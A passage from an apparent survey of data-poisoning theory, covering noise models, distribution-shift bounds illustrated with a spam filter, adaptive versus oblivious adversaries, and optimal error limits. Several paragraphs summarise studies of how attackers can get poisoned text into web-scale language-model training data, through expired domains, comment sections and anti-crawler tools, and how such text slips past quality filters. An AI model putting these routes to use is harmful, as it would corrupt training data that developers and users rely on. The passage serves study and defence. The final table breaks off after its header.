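Authors differ on whether all of this counts as poisoning. Diochnos uses the word only for an adversary who has a budget in advance and picks their targets, and calls it noise when chance determines the adversary's opportunities. He notes that early work sometimes treated poisoning as an extreme case of a noise model, and he separates the two to simplify his discussion. Blanc and colleagues do not make this distinction, and describe the study of malicious and nasty noise as closely related to the study of data poisoning.

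Nasty noise does not fit neatly into Diochnos's distinction between noise and poisoning. His introduction lists it as a noise model, but its adversary chooses which examples to corrupt, which is one of his two criteria for poisoning. The other is a budget fixed in advance. Nasty noise meets this criterion when the number of corrupted examples is fixed, but not when it is drawn from a binomial distribution. Because the name covers both versions, readers need to check each paper's definition to see what the adversary can do.

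Sosnin and colleagues use "unbounded" for an adversary who may replace up to k examples, because the new examples need not resemble the old ones. That adversary is still limited to k replacements, and the new examples must lie within a bounded range of inputs. The adversary who defeats every learner can poison any number of examples.

The distinction behind Diochnos's terms, whether the adversary can pick which examples to corrupt, matters at least in theory. Blanc and colleagues studied its effect on learners that must run in a reasonable time. If the learner has to handle every distribution of inputs, picking the targets gives the adversary essentially no advantage. Any class of concepts that such a learner can handle under malicious noise is also learnable under nasty noise at the same rate, with some loss of accuracy. If the distribution is fixed, the gap between the two can be arbitrarily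 large, under a standard assumption from cryptography. The proof uses concepts with a secret key hidden in their labels. If an adversary can only add false examples, the true ones remain, and the learner can use the contradictory labels for the same input to detect that this part of the key is unreliable. An adversary who replaces the true examples leaves no such contradiction. Blanc and colleagues call this concept class artificial and leave open whether any natural one behaves the same way.

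### Where a bound comes from in practice

A mathematician can choose η freely when proving a theorem, but a developer has to estimate it from who can write to the data, how much money or effort that takes, and how much of what they write remains in the data at training time.

The kind of bound that applies depends largely on what the attacker can write to. When a developer gathers data from several sources, some of them untrusted, Lu and colleagues consider it more realistic to assume that the attacker adds examples, because changing existing records would require breaking into the developer's database. Cinà and colleagues also consider a customer who supplies the data and pays another company to train the model. A dishonest contractor can alter all of the data and the training procedure, so a limit on η does not constrain it. The customer's test of the finished model does, because a model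 would fail that test if the attack had lowered its general accuracy.

Researchers have often assumed that an attacker can poison a large share of the training data. In their survey, Cinà and colleagues count a poisoned share of up to 10% as small and one of up to 30% as medium. A share of 10% may be realistic for a spam filter that learns from a few thousand user reports, but it is enormous for data from the public web.

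The best-known early estimate for web data comes from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2024). According to the summary in *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026), an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images, by spending about $60 on expired web domains that the collections still linked to. In a collection of 400 million images, 0.01% is 40,000 images, while a "small" share in the survey's sense would be 40 million.

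That estimate concerned particular collections with a particular weakness. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked how much of the general web an outsider could reach through public comment sections. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies most of the text in many language-model data sets, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then simulated the rest of the process offline, replacing real comments with their own text and running the pages through the steps that developers use to prepare training data. The injected text survived extraction from the page in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters for quality and language. Multiplying the three figures gives

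0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.13% of pages. By comparison, Wikipedia accounts for 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training data set.

The 0.13% is best read as a rough upper estimate for this one route. It assumes that an attacker tries every page and meets no moderator, and a page can show comments without letting strangers post. It is also a share of documents, not words. The injected texts averaged 37.5 words, so a page counted as poisoned may be almost entirely clean, and the poisoned share of words would be much lower. However, an attacker could use several routes at once.

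Some ways of getting poison into training data do not work. Advertisements put an outsider's text on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found that their main content does not appear in the text that crawlers extract. Rewriting the training data with another language model, as some developers do, removed much of the more artificial poison, such as strings meant to trigger nonsense, but about two thirds of the false claims written in ordinary prose survived.

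Zhang and colleagues measured how much text from anti-crawler tools had already entered public web datasets. Opponents of AI use these tools against web crawlers. Some trap the crawler in an endless maze of generated pages, and one, Poison Fountain, serves it text and code with deliberate mistakes. Common Crawl contained 564 distinct documents from three addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. One page from a crawler trap had reached FineWeb, a published training dataset. These numbers are tiny, but they cover only addresses the researchers knew about.

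The results on filtering are more worrying for anyone relying on filters to keep η low. Zhang and colleagues checked samples of Poison Fountain's code by hand and found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of them. Yet a public filtering procedure for code let through 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, against 95.0% of ordinary code. A trivial change in punctuation raised the share of crawler-trap text that passed filtering from 16.4% to 91.9%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such filters test a document's format but not whether its content is correct.

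The lower the survival rate, the more material an attacker has to supply. Based on figures from Graf and colleagues, about one comment in 25 makes it from a page into the training data, so the attacker must post about 25 comments for each poisoned document. For code that passes the filter 93.6% of the time, the attacker has to supply only about 7% more documents than without the filter.

The attacker's share also depends on the amount of honest data. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that, between 2023 and 2024, more than 28% of the most actively maintained and important sources in C4, another web data set, became fully closed to AI crawlers. If honest publishers withdraw and attackers do not, η rises even though the attackers add no data.

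## How manipulated training data amounts to a different training distribution

An adversary who supplies a share η of the training data changes how often each kind of example appears in it. In Huber's contamination model, they draw these examples from a distribution Q that they choose in advance, and the training distribution is the mixture

P′ = (1 − η)P + ηQ.

For any event A, the mixture gives

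P′(A) − P(A) = η(Q(A) − P(A)).

The difference in brackets lies between −1 and 1, so the total variation distance between P and P′ is at most η. An adversary who supplies 1% of the data can change the frequency of any kind of example by at most one percentage point. The distance reaches η only if all the examples Q produces never occur under P.

Removing or replacing examples also moves the distribution by at most η. Suppose the adversary removes a share η of the mail by a rule fixed in advance. The probability that an email is one the rule removes is η under P and 0 under P′, and no other event's probability changes by more than that. An oblivious adversary who replaces examples may choose any P′ within distance η of P.

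### An example with one word

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 clean messages contain the word "invoice" and 10 of those 50 are spam. The adversary adds 50 more messages with that word, all labelled spam. Now 60 of the 100 messages with the word are labelled spam. The spam rate among messages with "invoice" has risen from 20% to 60% in the training data, but it is still 20% in the mail the filter will receive in use.

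If the filter can use only the word "invoice" to classify the messages that contain it, the best rule for P is to pass them all, and the best rule for P′ is to block them all. To compare the two rules, we treat the proportions in the data as probabilities and assume that the filter classifies all other mail correctly.

| Rule for messages with "invoice" | Error on the poisoned data (P′) | Error in use (P) |
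|---|---|---|
| Pass them | 60 of 1,050, or 5.7% | 10 of 1,000, or 1% |
| Block them | 40 of 1,050, or 3.8% | 40 of 1,000, or 4% |

A learner that minimises the error under P′ blocks the messages and is wrong on 4% of the mail it meets in use. Without the poisoning, it could have been wrong on only 1%.

A test on held-out data from the poisoned collection would not alert the developer, because the 3.8% it measures is close to the 4% that users will experience. The 5.7% for the rule the learner rejected is the misleading figure.

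Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar (2021), in *Property Inference from Poisoning*, give a general formula for this effect. Let t be the share of clean messages that contain the word and r the spam rate among them. If the adversary's messages all contain the word, carry the label "spam" and otherwise resemble clean messages with the word, the spam rate in the training data becomes

[η + t(1 − η)r] / [η + t(1 − η)].

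In our example η is 50/1,050, t is 0.05 and r is 0.2, which gives 0.6. The best rule for P′ changes once this rate exceeds one half, which happens when

η/(1 − η) > t(1 − 2r).

The left side is the number of added messages per clean message, and the right side is the extra error that the attack causes in use. The right side is 0.03 in our example, so 31 added messages would have been enough and the other 19 made no difference to the filter. The adversary therefore has to add slightly more than one message per thousand clean ones for each 0.1 percentage points of extra error. If 500 of the 1,000 clean messages contained "invoice", with the same spam rate, the attack would take 301 added messages. A word is easier to turn into a sign of spam when few clean emails contain it, as Chase and colleagues explain using the word "security".

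Chase and colleagues used poisoning to extract information about a model's training data. Suppose several companies pool their email to train a filter, and one of them wants to know how often "invoice" appears in the others' mail. It adds 50 poisoned messages to 1,000 clean ones. If the word appears in 5% of the clean mail, the filter will block messages with "invoice". If it appears in 10%, the company would have needed more than 60 poisoned messages, and the filter will still pass them. The company can tell the two cases apart by sending the filter one message containing the word. Chase and colleagues correctly guessed which of two frequencies was true more than 90% of the time by poisoning about 10% of the data, in experiments with logistic regression and neural networks on census records and Enron emails. The attack works only if the trained model closely follows P′, the distribution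 of the poisoned data, so its success is evidence that ordinary models do.

### A bound on the damage

We can bound the damage without knowing anything about the emails or the rules. Let the loss of a hypothesis h on an example be a number between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Write L_P(h) for the average loss of h under P, and τ for the total variation distance between P and P′.

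The average of a quantity between 0 and 1 can be found from the probabilities that it exceeds each level u:

L_P(h) = ∫₀¹ P(loss of h > u) du.

For each level u between 0 and 1, "the loss of h exceeds u" is an event, so its probability differs between P and P′ by at most τ. The expected loss is the average of these probabilities over u, so L_P(h) and L_P′(h) also differ by at most τ.

Now let h* be the best hypothesis under P and h′ the best under P′. Then

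L_P(h′) ≤ L_P′(h′) + τ ≤ L_P′(h*) + τ ≤ L_P(h*) + 2τ.

The first and last steps each replace one distribution with the other, which adds at most τ to the loss. The middle step holds because no hypothesis has a lower loss than h′ under P′. A learner that minimises the average loss under P′ therefore chooses a hypothesis whose loss in use is at most 2τ higher than that of the best one available.

A learner with a finite sample will not find h′ exactly. If its hypothesis is within α of the best under P′, the bound becomes 2τ + α. More data drawn from P′ reduces α but does not change the 2τ term.

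In the "invoice" example, the event that changes most is "the message is spam and contains 'invoice'", which rises from 1% to 5.7%. So τ is about 4.7 percentage points and the bound is 9.4 points, about three times the actual damage of 3 points. To reach the bound, the poisoning would have to make the good rule look worse by τ and the bad rule look better by τ. It made the good rule look 4.7 points worse, but the bad rule only 0.2 points better.

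For an adversary who can only add examples, the mixture formula gives a tighter bound. The loss under P′ is (1 − η) times the loss under P plus η times the loss under Q. Since h′ does at least as well as h* under P′, any advantage of h* under P must be offset by an advantage of h′ under Q, which is at most 1. This gives

L_P(h′) − L_P(h*) ≤ η/(1 − η),

or 5 percentage points for 50 messages added to 1,000. With 31 added messages the bound is 3.1 points and the damage is still 3, so there is little room to improve it.

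The factor of 2 in the general bound matters for adversaries who can edit. If the adversary relabels 16 of the 40 legitimate "invoice" messages as spam, the training data contain 26 spam messages and 24 legitimate ones with the word, and the learner blocks them all. The distance τ is 1.6 points, so the bound is 3.2 points, and the damage is again 3. Relabelling takes about half as many messages as adding because each relabelled message removes evidence for the good rule and adds evidence for the bad one. An adversary who could only delete would need to remove 31 legitimate messages.

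The same factor appears in the more basic problem of deciding which of two known distributions a sample came from. In *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) compared how much data the best test needs under different kinds of contamination. Up to a constant factor, the test needs no more data against an adversary who may choose any P′ within distance η than against one who adds examples at rate 2η. They also show that this does not hold in general if 2η is replaced by a smaller multiple of η.

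### Losses with no upper limit

The derivation fails if the loss can be arbitrarily large. The integral then runs over levels from 0 to infinity, and a difference of at most τ at each level can add up to any amount. Squared error, which the mean minimises on average, is one such loss. The single bad value among 1,000 zeros, which moved the mean to 1,000, shifts the distribution by only 0.001, but the squared error of that mean on the clean values is 1,000,000. If the loss cannot exceed some number B, the bound is 2Bτ, which is useless when B is large.

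Classifiers can have the same problem, even though their error rate never exceeds 1, because many learners minimise another loss in place of the number of mistakes. One that Papernot and colleagues mention is the hinge loss, which grows the further an example falls on the wrong side of the boundary. Suppose every clean email has a single feature x, which is 1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. Let y be the label, also 1 or −1. The learner chooses a weight w, flags an email as spam if wx is positive, and minimises the average of

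max(0, 1 − ywx).

On clean data, w = 1 makes the loss zero and classifies every email correctly. Suppose the adversary replaces one email in a thousand with one labeled "legitimate" that has x = 2,000. At w = 1, each poisoned email has a loss of 2,001, which raises the average to about 2. At w = −1/2,000, each poisoned email has zero loss and each clean email has a loss of about 1. This negative weight gives the lowest average loss, so the learner selects it and misclassifies every clean email.

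In this example the distance τ is 0.001, so a learner that minimised the number of mistakes would be at most 0.2 percentage points worse than the best rule. The guarantee therefore depends on which loss the learner minimises as well as on how far the distribution has moved. Capping the hinge loss would restore the bound for the capped loss, but the capped loss is not convex and so is harder to minimise.

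### Adversaries who see the sample first

Papernot and colleagues' claim that poisoning alters the training distribution is exactly true for the oblivious adversaries considered so far. But *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021), by Blanc, Lange, Malik and Tan, says that security and machine learning researchers use "data poisoning" to mean adding examples after seeing the sample. An adversary who does this is adaptive, so we need to know whether the claim also holds for adaptive adversaries.

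The difference hardly matters for empirical risk minimisation over a class of rules that is learnable without an adversary. Editing a share η of the sample changes any rule's training error by at most η, whichever edits the adversary chooses. If every rule's error on the clean sample is within α of its true error, the learner chooses a rule whose true error is at most 2η + 2α above that of the best rule. This is the earlier argument applied to the sample instead of the distribution.

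Other algorithms can be much more fragile. A badly designed learner might return one rule if the number of spam messages in its sample is even and another if it is odd. An adaptive adversary can count the spam messages and choose the outcome by changing a single label, but an oblivious adversary with a small η has almost no control over whether the number is even. If the clean rate of spam is 40%, moving it to 41% or 39% leaves the chance of an even number in a large sample very close to one half.

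Training on a random subsample fixes this learner. Suppose it draws 1,000 messages at random from a collection of a million after the adversary has finished. The adversary can still make the number of spam messages in the whole collection even or odd, but this has almost no effect on whether the number in the subsample is even or odd. Subsampling prevents the adversary from coordinating the examples that the learner will see. It does not lower the share of poisoned examples, which is the same on average in the subsample as in the collection.

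Blanc and Valiant prove that this works for every algorithm and for every corruption model that fits their definition of a price for each change. Take an algorithm that uses n examples. Let the adaptive adversary corrupt a data set of m examples, and run the algorithm on n of them chosen at random. Now choose any yes-or-no test of the result, such as "the filter's error is above 5%". The highest probability of a "yes" that the adaptive adversary can achieve differs by at most γ from the highest that the oblivious adversary can achieve against the original algorithm, provided that m is of order

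n⁴(ln d)²/γ⁴.

Here d is the largest number of forms one example can take after the adversary acts, including its original form. If the adversary can only flip a label between spam and legitimate, d is 2. If they can replace an email with any other email, d is the number of possible emails.

The required data set grows only polynomially with n, but it is far too large to use. For n = 1,000, γ = 0.1 and label flips, the expression is about 5 × 10¹⁵, not counting an unknown constant factor. For an adversary who can substitute any text of 8,000 bits, the expression is 64 million times larger. Blanc and Valiant still recommend that practitioners try subsampling when unsure which kind of adversary they face. The theorem gives a sufficient size, and much smaller data sets may be enough for a particular algorithm.

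### Why the subsample looks like independent draws

The proof cannot simply find, for each adaptive adversary, one distribution P′ whose independent draws look like the subsample, because for some adversaries no such distribution exists. Blanc and Valiant show this with coin tosses. Let the clean examples be tosses of a fair coin, and let the adversary change up to half of them. The adversary looks at the sample and changes every toss to whichever side came up more often. The learner then receives either all heads or all tails, each with probability one half. Independent draws from a single P′ cannot reproduce this, because a P′ that never gives a mixed sample must give heads every time or tails every time, and then the other outcome would never occur.

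But an oblivious adversary can produce the same data by tossing their own coin beforehand and committing to "always heads" or "always tails" based on the result. Both distributions are within distance one half of the fair coin, so both are allowed. Blanc and Valiant prove that after subsampling, every adaptive adversary is close to some random choice among oblivious ones. At least one of those oblivious adversaries must do at least as well as their average, so the adaptive adversary has almost no advantage over the best oblivious one.

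If n is much smaller than √m, drawing n examples without replacement from a fixed list of m is almost the same as drawing them independently, because independent draws would rarely pick the same entry twice. For n = 100 and m = 1,000,000, the chance of a repeat is about 0.5%. We could therefore treat each possible corrupted data set as its own distribution.

However, the oblivious adversary might not have been able to choose such a distribution. A list of a million emails gives probability zero to nearly all the emails that P might produce, so its distance from P can be close to 1 even if nobody has tampered with it. Blanc and Valiant therefore group the possible data sets by the values of a limited number of randomly chosen examples. Fixing those values makes the remaining examples nearly independent of each other within small subsets. The groups are also broad enough that the average distribution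 within each one is close, on average, to a distribution the oblivious adversary could have chosen.

### What secrecy protects

The two adversaries differ only in whether they see the sample, so Blanc and Valiant conclude from the theorem that keeping a data set private adds little robustness.

A developer who collects far more data than they need therefore gains little from keeping the collection secret, as long as they train on a random part of it. But they need to keep the random selection secret until the adversary can no longer make changes. Suppose the developer will train on 1,000 examples out of a million, and the adversary can edit 1% of the collection, or 10,000 examples. An adversary who could predict the selection could replace the entire training set.

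The conclusion also concerns only the contents of the sample, not the secrecy of the learning algorithm, because both adversaries in the theorem may tailor their changes to the algorithm.

### Problems where seeing the sample helps

A learner sometimes needs more data to defend against an adaptive adversary than against an oblivious one. Blanc and Valiant cite a result by Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) on Gaussian mean testing, where the learner must decide whether the mean of a normal distribution in many dimensions is zero or some distance from zero. For suitable settings of the problem, n examples are enough if an oblivious adversary adds the false ones, but an adaptive adversary raises the requirement to about n^(4/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. If n is a million, n^(4/3) is 100 million.

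Blanc and Valiant found a larger gap in a problem where the adversary only deletes data. The data come from a uniform distribution on an unknown subset of N possible values, and the learner has to estimate the subset's size to within a constant factor. About √N examples are enough against an oblivious adversary, but the learner needs about N against an adaptive one, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

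The gap is possible because the number of repeated values in a sample is a clue to the size of the subset they came from. A learner that draws 2,000 values from a subset of 100,000 will see about 20 pairs of equal values, but only about 2 if the subset has a million. An adaptive adversary who may delete 5% of the sample can find and delete all the repeats, which makes the two cases look nearly alike. An oblivious adversary must decide which values to make rarer without knowing which will repeat. Deleting 5% of the distribution in advance can raise the expected number of pairs from 20 to about 21 but cannot lower it.

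In this problem the adaptive adversary increases the data requirement from n to roughly n². The exponent of 4 in the general theorem might therefore come down, but not below 2.

The requirement can go from finite to infinite if the number of possible examples is unlimited. Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025), in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, study learners that have to estimate a whole distribution. Their example is a family of distributions. In each one, most of the probability is on a value that the whole family shares, a smaller part is spread evenly over a finite set of values, and the smallest part is on a marker that identifies the set. Without an adversary, the learner can identify the distribution exactly once it sees the marker.

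An adaptive adversary who can delete examples removes the markers. If the set is much larger than the sample, the remaining values almost never repeat, and the learner cannot distinguish a huge set from a much smaller subset of it. An adaptive adversary who can only add examples can also keep the learner from identifying the set, by inserting false markers. The adversary picks another set that contains all the values in the sample and adds its marker, so the learner has markers for two sets and no evidence against either.

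An oblivious adversary must choose the false set before the draw, so a large enough sample is likely to contain values outside it. Lechner and colleagues cite a general theorem by Ben-David and colleagues (2023) that any family of distributions learnable from clean data remains learnable when an oblivious adversary adds examples. The new result shows that this is false for adaptive adversaries, even if the learner is allowed an error of any fixed multiple of η.

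This does not contradict Blanc and Valiant, because the size of their data set grows with the logarithm of d, and d is infinite here. Lechner and colleagues conclude that some dependence on the number of possible examples is unavoidable for learning distributions, though they call their problem somewhat contrived. Computer data always have finite precision, and Blanc and Valiant point out that ln d is then usually at most polynomial in n. For spam filters, the result is therefore more a warning about large gaps than about impossibility.

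An adaptive adversary has a very small advantage over an oblivious one when the task is to tell which of two known distributions the data came from. Vallinayagam and colleagues show that this task requires at most a constant factor more data against an adaptive adversary with rate η than against an oblivious one with rate (1 + δ)η, for any fixed δ > 0. The constant depends on δ but not on the two distributions.

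For some pairs of distributions, however, the amount of data needed rises steeply when η grows by a vanishing fraction of itself. Vallinayagam and colleagues also give cases where a test designed for a rate slightly below the true one becomes no better than guessing as the sample grows, with its two error probabilities approaching a sum of 1. For a defender who is uncertain about η, a wrong estimate may therefore do more harm than an adversary who sees the data.

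### Learners with limited time

The bound of 2τ assumes that the learner can find the best hypothesis under P′, which may take too long if there are many hypotheses. Blanc and colleagues note that, without a time limit, searching all the hypotheses gives an error proportional to η under both malicious noise, where the adversary corrupts randomly selected examples, and nasty noise, where the adversary chooses which examples to corrupt. They therefore compare the two models for efficient learners, whose running time is polynomial in the number of features and the other parameters.

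If an efficient learner achieves error ε under malicious noise at rate η for every distribution of inputs, they prove that another efficient learner achieves error

1.01(ε(1 − η) + η)

under nasty noise at the same rate. With η = 0.02 and ε = 0.03, the error rises from 3% to about 5%. The proof passes through Huber contamination and total variation shifts, and uses Blanc and Valiant's theorem to get from the shifts to nasty noise.

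For a fixed distribution, they prove that the gap can be arbitrarily large, assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert). For any number r, they construct a class of concepts and a noise rate η such that, when the inputs are uniformly distributed, an efficient algorithm learns the class to high accuracy under malicious noise at rate η, but no efficient algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r.

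This gap already exists between two oblivious adversaries, one who adds examples and one who may also remove true ones, so the nasty adversary's view of the sample does not explain it. This follows from Blanc and Valiant's theorem, because subsampling keeps an efficient algorithm efficient. If an efficient algorithm could handle every P′ within distance η/r of P, another could handle nasty noise at that rate. Under the mixture formula, P′ gives every event at least 1 − η times its clean probability, so every kind of clean example remains almost as common as before. An adversary who replaces examples can eliminate a rare kind altogether. Two training distributions equally far from P can therefore differ greatly in how hard they make it to learn P.

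The gap shrinks to a factor of two for algorithms that ignore contradictory examples. Adding the same email twice, once as spam and once as legitimate, does not change what such an algorithm returns. Empirical risk minimisation has this property when it minimises the number of mistakes, because every rule misclassifies exactly one of the two copies. Blanc and colleagues show that if an efficient algorithm of this kind tolerates malicious noise at rate η, then an efficient learner exists for nasty noise at rate cη, for any constant c below one half. They also show that this fails in general for constants above one half, again assuming one-way functions exist.

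The factor of two arises for the same reason as in the "invoice" example. An adversary who can only add examples needs two additions to match one replacement. The first is a copy of the true example with the opposite label, which cancels it, and the second is the false example that the replacement would have inserted.

Vallinayagam and colleagues cite 2017 work that gives evidence of a similar gap in a standard statistical problem, estimating the mean of a normal distribution in many dimensions. For the same η, and within broad but restricted families of efficient algorithms, the amount of data needed can be more than polynomially larger when the adversary may choose any P′ within distance η than when they may only add examples.

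## The best accuracy a learner can reach against a bounded adversary

The upper limits on damage derived so far, such as η/(1 − η) for an adversary who adds examples, leave open whether a cleverer learner could do better. To settle that, we need a lower limit, meaning an error that the adversary can force on every learner, however much data it has. Kearns and Li proved one for malicious noise in 1993. If the adversary may replace each example with probability η, and

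η ≥ ε/(1 + ε),

then no learner can guarantee an error below ε. For a target error of 10%, a rate of about 9.1% is enough to defeat every learner.

### One rare email

The proof needs two concepts that agree on one input and disagree on another, and almost every concept class contains such a pair. For example, let c₁ label an email as spam if it contains "free" and "prize", and let c₂ also require "click". An email u with all three words is spam under both concepts, but an email v without "click" that contains the other two is spam under c₁ and legitimate under c₂.

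Now suppose that all mail consists of copies of these two emails, with probability 1 − ε for u and ε for v. Each time the adversary gets the chance to replace an example, they insert v with the wrong label. This is the method of induced distributions, as Diochnos applies it to a learner with a single source of examples. For ε = 0.1 and η = 0.1/1.1, or about 0.091, the learner receives each kind of example with these probabilities:

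| Example | If c₁ is true | If c₂ is true |
|---|---|---|
| u, labelled spam | (1 − η)(1 − ε) = 0.818 | (1 − η)(1 − ε) = 0.818 |
| v, labelled spam | (1 − η)ε = 0.091 | η = 0.091 |
| v, labelled legitimate | η = 0.091 | (1 − η)ε = 0.091 |

The two columns are equal because (1 − η)ε = η when η = ε/(1 + ε). The learner therefore gets the same data whichever concept is true. If it labels v correctly with probability 1 − δ under c₁, it mislabels v with the same probability under c₂, and a rule that mislabels v has an error of at least ε. Since the target is an error strictly below ε, the learner fails when the noise rate equals ε/(1 + ε), and can only tolerate a strictly lower rate.

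An adversary needs half the data to balance the evidence on all mail, but far less to balance it only on v, which is rare. The lower the target error, the rarer v can be, so a learner that aims for an error of 1% can tolerate a noise rate of at most about 0.99%.

Just below the threshold, learning is possible but expensive. Write η = ε/(1 + ε) − Δ. In the two-email example, v then arrives with its true label slightly more often than with the false one, and the gap is (1 + ε)Δ. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (1999), in *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise*, proved that a learner needs on the order of

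ε/Δ² + d/Δ

examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the VC dimension of the concept class, the largest number of inputs that its concepts can label in every possible way. For ε = 0.1, the first term is 1,000 when the noise rate is 0.01 below the threshold and 100,000 when it is 0.001 below.

Solving the threshold η = ε/(1 + ε) for ε gives a lower limit on the error, η/(1 − η). Empirical risk minimisation reaches this limit. Let c be the true concept, h the rule the learner returns and m the number of examples, of which about ηm are corrupted.

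1. The concept c is wrong only on corrupted examples, so it makes at most ηm errors on the sample.
2. The rule h makes no more errors on the sample than c does, so it makes at most ηm errors on the clean examples.
3. There are about (1 − η)m clean examples, so h is wrong on a share of at most η/(1 − η) of them.

Coin tosses determine which examples stay clean, so the clean examples are independent draws from P. With enough clean examples, h's error on them is close to its error in use.

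### When the adversary picks the examples

Under nasty noise, the adversary can choose genuine copies of v and relabel them, rather than having to offset copies they cannot change, as under malicious noise. Suppose v makes up a share 2η of all mail. The adversary relabels half of the copies of v, which uses the whole budget, and v then arrives equally often with each label whichever concept is true. A rule that gives v one fixed label has an error of 2η under one of the two concepts. At η = 0.1, v can make up 20% of the mail, compared with 11.1% under malicious noise.

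In *PAC learning with nasty noise*, Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002) showed that empirical risk minimisation keeps the error to about 2η, and no learner that returns a fixed rule can improve on this. The upper limit on the error follows from the same reasoning as the 2τ bound.

The attack on v changes only labels, so the limit of 2η also holds for an adversary who picks examples but cannot alter the emails. Being able to rewrite the emails as well gives the adversary no further advantage against a learner that returns a fixed rule.

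### Predictions with a coin toss

These lower limits apply to deterministic hypotheses, which always give the same email the same label. Suppose the filter tosses a fair coin each time it receives v. It then mislabels half the copies, so in the first example its error is ε/2 under either concept, or 5% instead of 10%. The coin gives the filter no information about v, but it prevents the worse outcome, in which the filter mislabels every copy.

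The filter has to toss the coin at inference. A learner that tossed it once during training and always used the resulting label would also have an average error of ε/2. But its error would be ε half the time, so it couldn't guarantee an error of ε/2 with high probability, as PAC learning requires.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that no learner of this kind can guarantee an error below η/(2(1 − η)) under malicious noise, which is half the limit for deterministic hypotheses. They could approach this bound only with a sample larger than the number of possible inputs. With a sample proportional to the VC dimension, they achieved an error of 6/7 of the deterministic limit, and they asked whether a learner could do better with a sample of reasonable size.

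*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) gives a learner whose error is about half the corruption rate η when η is small. It looks for a randomised hypothesis h such that, for every concept c in the class, the share of examples that fit c but that h mislabels is at most half the share that do not fit c. Because h is random, each example in the first share is weighted by the probability that h mislabels it. Only corrupted examples fail to fit the true concept, and they make up about η of the sample, so the clean examples that h mislabels make up at most about η/2. Dividing by the share of clean examples, 1 − η, bounds the error on clean examples at about η/(2(1 − η)). Empirical risk minimisation guarantees only that the first share is no larger than the second, so its error can be twice as large.

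By the minimax theorem of game theory, one hypothesis can satisfy the condition for every concept at once if, for each way of weighting the concepts, some hypothesis satisfies it on average. We can check this one email at a time. Suppose concepts with 60% of the weight label an email as spam.

- If its label in the data is "spam", 60% of the weight fits the label and 40% does not. The probability that h mislabels it may be at most half of 40/60, or one third.
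- If its label is "legitimate", the proportions are reversed, and the probability may be at most half of 60/40, or three quarters.

A hypothesis that flags the email with a probability between 67% and 75% meets both requirements. It is somewhat more decisive than the 60% vote but less decisive than a majority vote, which would flag the email every time.

To find a suitable h, Blanc's learner starts with a single concept and repeatedly adds weight to the concept for which the current hypothesis violates the condition most. It finds that concept by empirical risk minimisation on a reweighted sample. To come within α of the optimal error, the learner needs rounds in proportion to 1/α and examples in proportion to d/α². The finished hypothesis usually labels an email by majority vote among seven concepts drawn at random according to their weights. Blanc also proves that labelling each email with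 a single randomly drawn concept cannot, in general, reach the optimal error.

The advantage of random predictions comes from inputs like v that make up a noticeable share of the mail. If every email is rare, the learner can toss a coin in advance for each possible email and store the results. The errors then average out over many different emails, so the stored rule is about as accurate as the randomised one. Deterministic hypotheses can therefore also reach Blanc's lower error rates when no input is common.

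Blanc argues that practitioners have little reason not to memorise the labels of common inputs. But memorising v's training labels does not help against the adversary who attacks v, because half of those labels are false. Someone would have to look up the true label, which takes little effort for a single email that accounts for a tenth of the mail.

### Hiding a common email

Before Blanc's work, the best possible error for randomised hypotheses under nasty noise was known only to lie between η and 2η. Blanc shows that this error is 3η/2 if the learner does not know how often each input occurs under P, and η if it does.

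The learner built for malicious noise already achieves an error of 3η/2. The remaining clean examples that its hypothesis mislabels make up at most η/2 of the sample. The adversary replaced a further fraction η of the original examples, and the hypothesis may be wrong on all of them.

Blanc's proof that no learner can do better uses an adversary who hides an email. Let η = 0.1, and suppose about 1,000 different emails each make up 0.08% of the mail, while two more, a and b, make up about 10% each. The adversary replaces nearly all the copies of a with wrongly labeled copies of b. They keep only as many copies of a as there are of each rare email, and give those the wrong label too. The learner then sees b in 20% of the examples, half with each label, along with about 1,000 equally rare emails. One of these is a, with the wrong label, but the learner can't tell which.

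The learner's best option is to trust the labels of the rare emails, since most of them are right. It then gets a wrong, which adds 10 percentage points to its error rate in use, and tossing a coin for b adds another 5. The total error rate is 15%, or 3η/2. A malicious adversary could not carry out this attack, because it cannot choose to remove the genuine copies of a.

Suppose the learner also has a sample of unlabelled mail that the adversary has not touched. The sample shows that a makes up 10% of real mail, compared with only 0.08% of the training data, so the few labels on a are no longer good evidence. If the learner tosses a coin for a as well, the error from that email falls from 10% to 5%, and the total error falls to 10%, or η.

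Blanc's general method uses the same two clues, suspicious labels and shifts in frequency. For each candidate concept, the learner estimates the smallest share of the data that the adversary must have changed if that concept were true. It then looks for a hypothesis whose error against each concept is at most the estimate for that concept. Apart from sampling error, the estimate for the true concept is at most η, so the hypothesis has an error of at most about η. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the method needs on the order of d/α⁴ unlabelled emails, more than the d/α² labelled ones. Unlabelled mail is usually cheaper to collect, but it helps here only if the adversary cannot influence it.

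An adversary who can only change labels cannot hide an email, because the emails in the training data still have their natural frequencies. The best error a randomised hypothesis can reach is then η, and reaching it does not require a separate trusted sample. Blanc measures this error against the true concept. A developer who measured it against the corrupted labels would find that ordinary empirical risk minimisation has an error of about η, but that figure does not measure how the filter will perform on correctly labelled mail.

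The table gives the lowest error that a learner can guarantee, ignoring sampling error. The last column gives the corruption rate at which this error reaches one half, which is no better than a coin toss.

| Adversary | Hypothesis | Best guaranteed error | η = 0.01 | η = 0.1 | Rate at which it reaches one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
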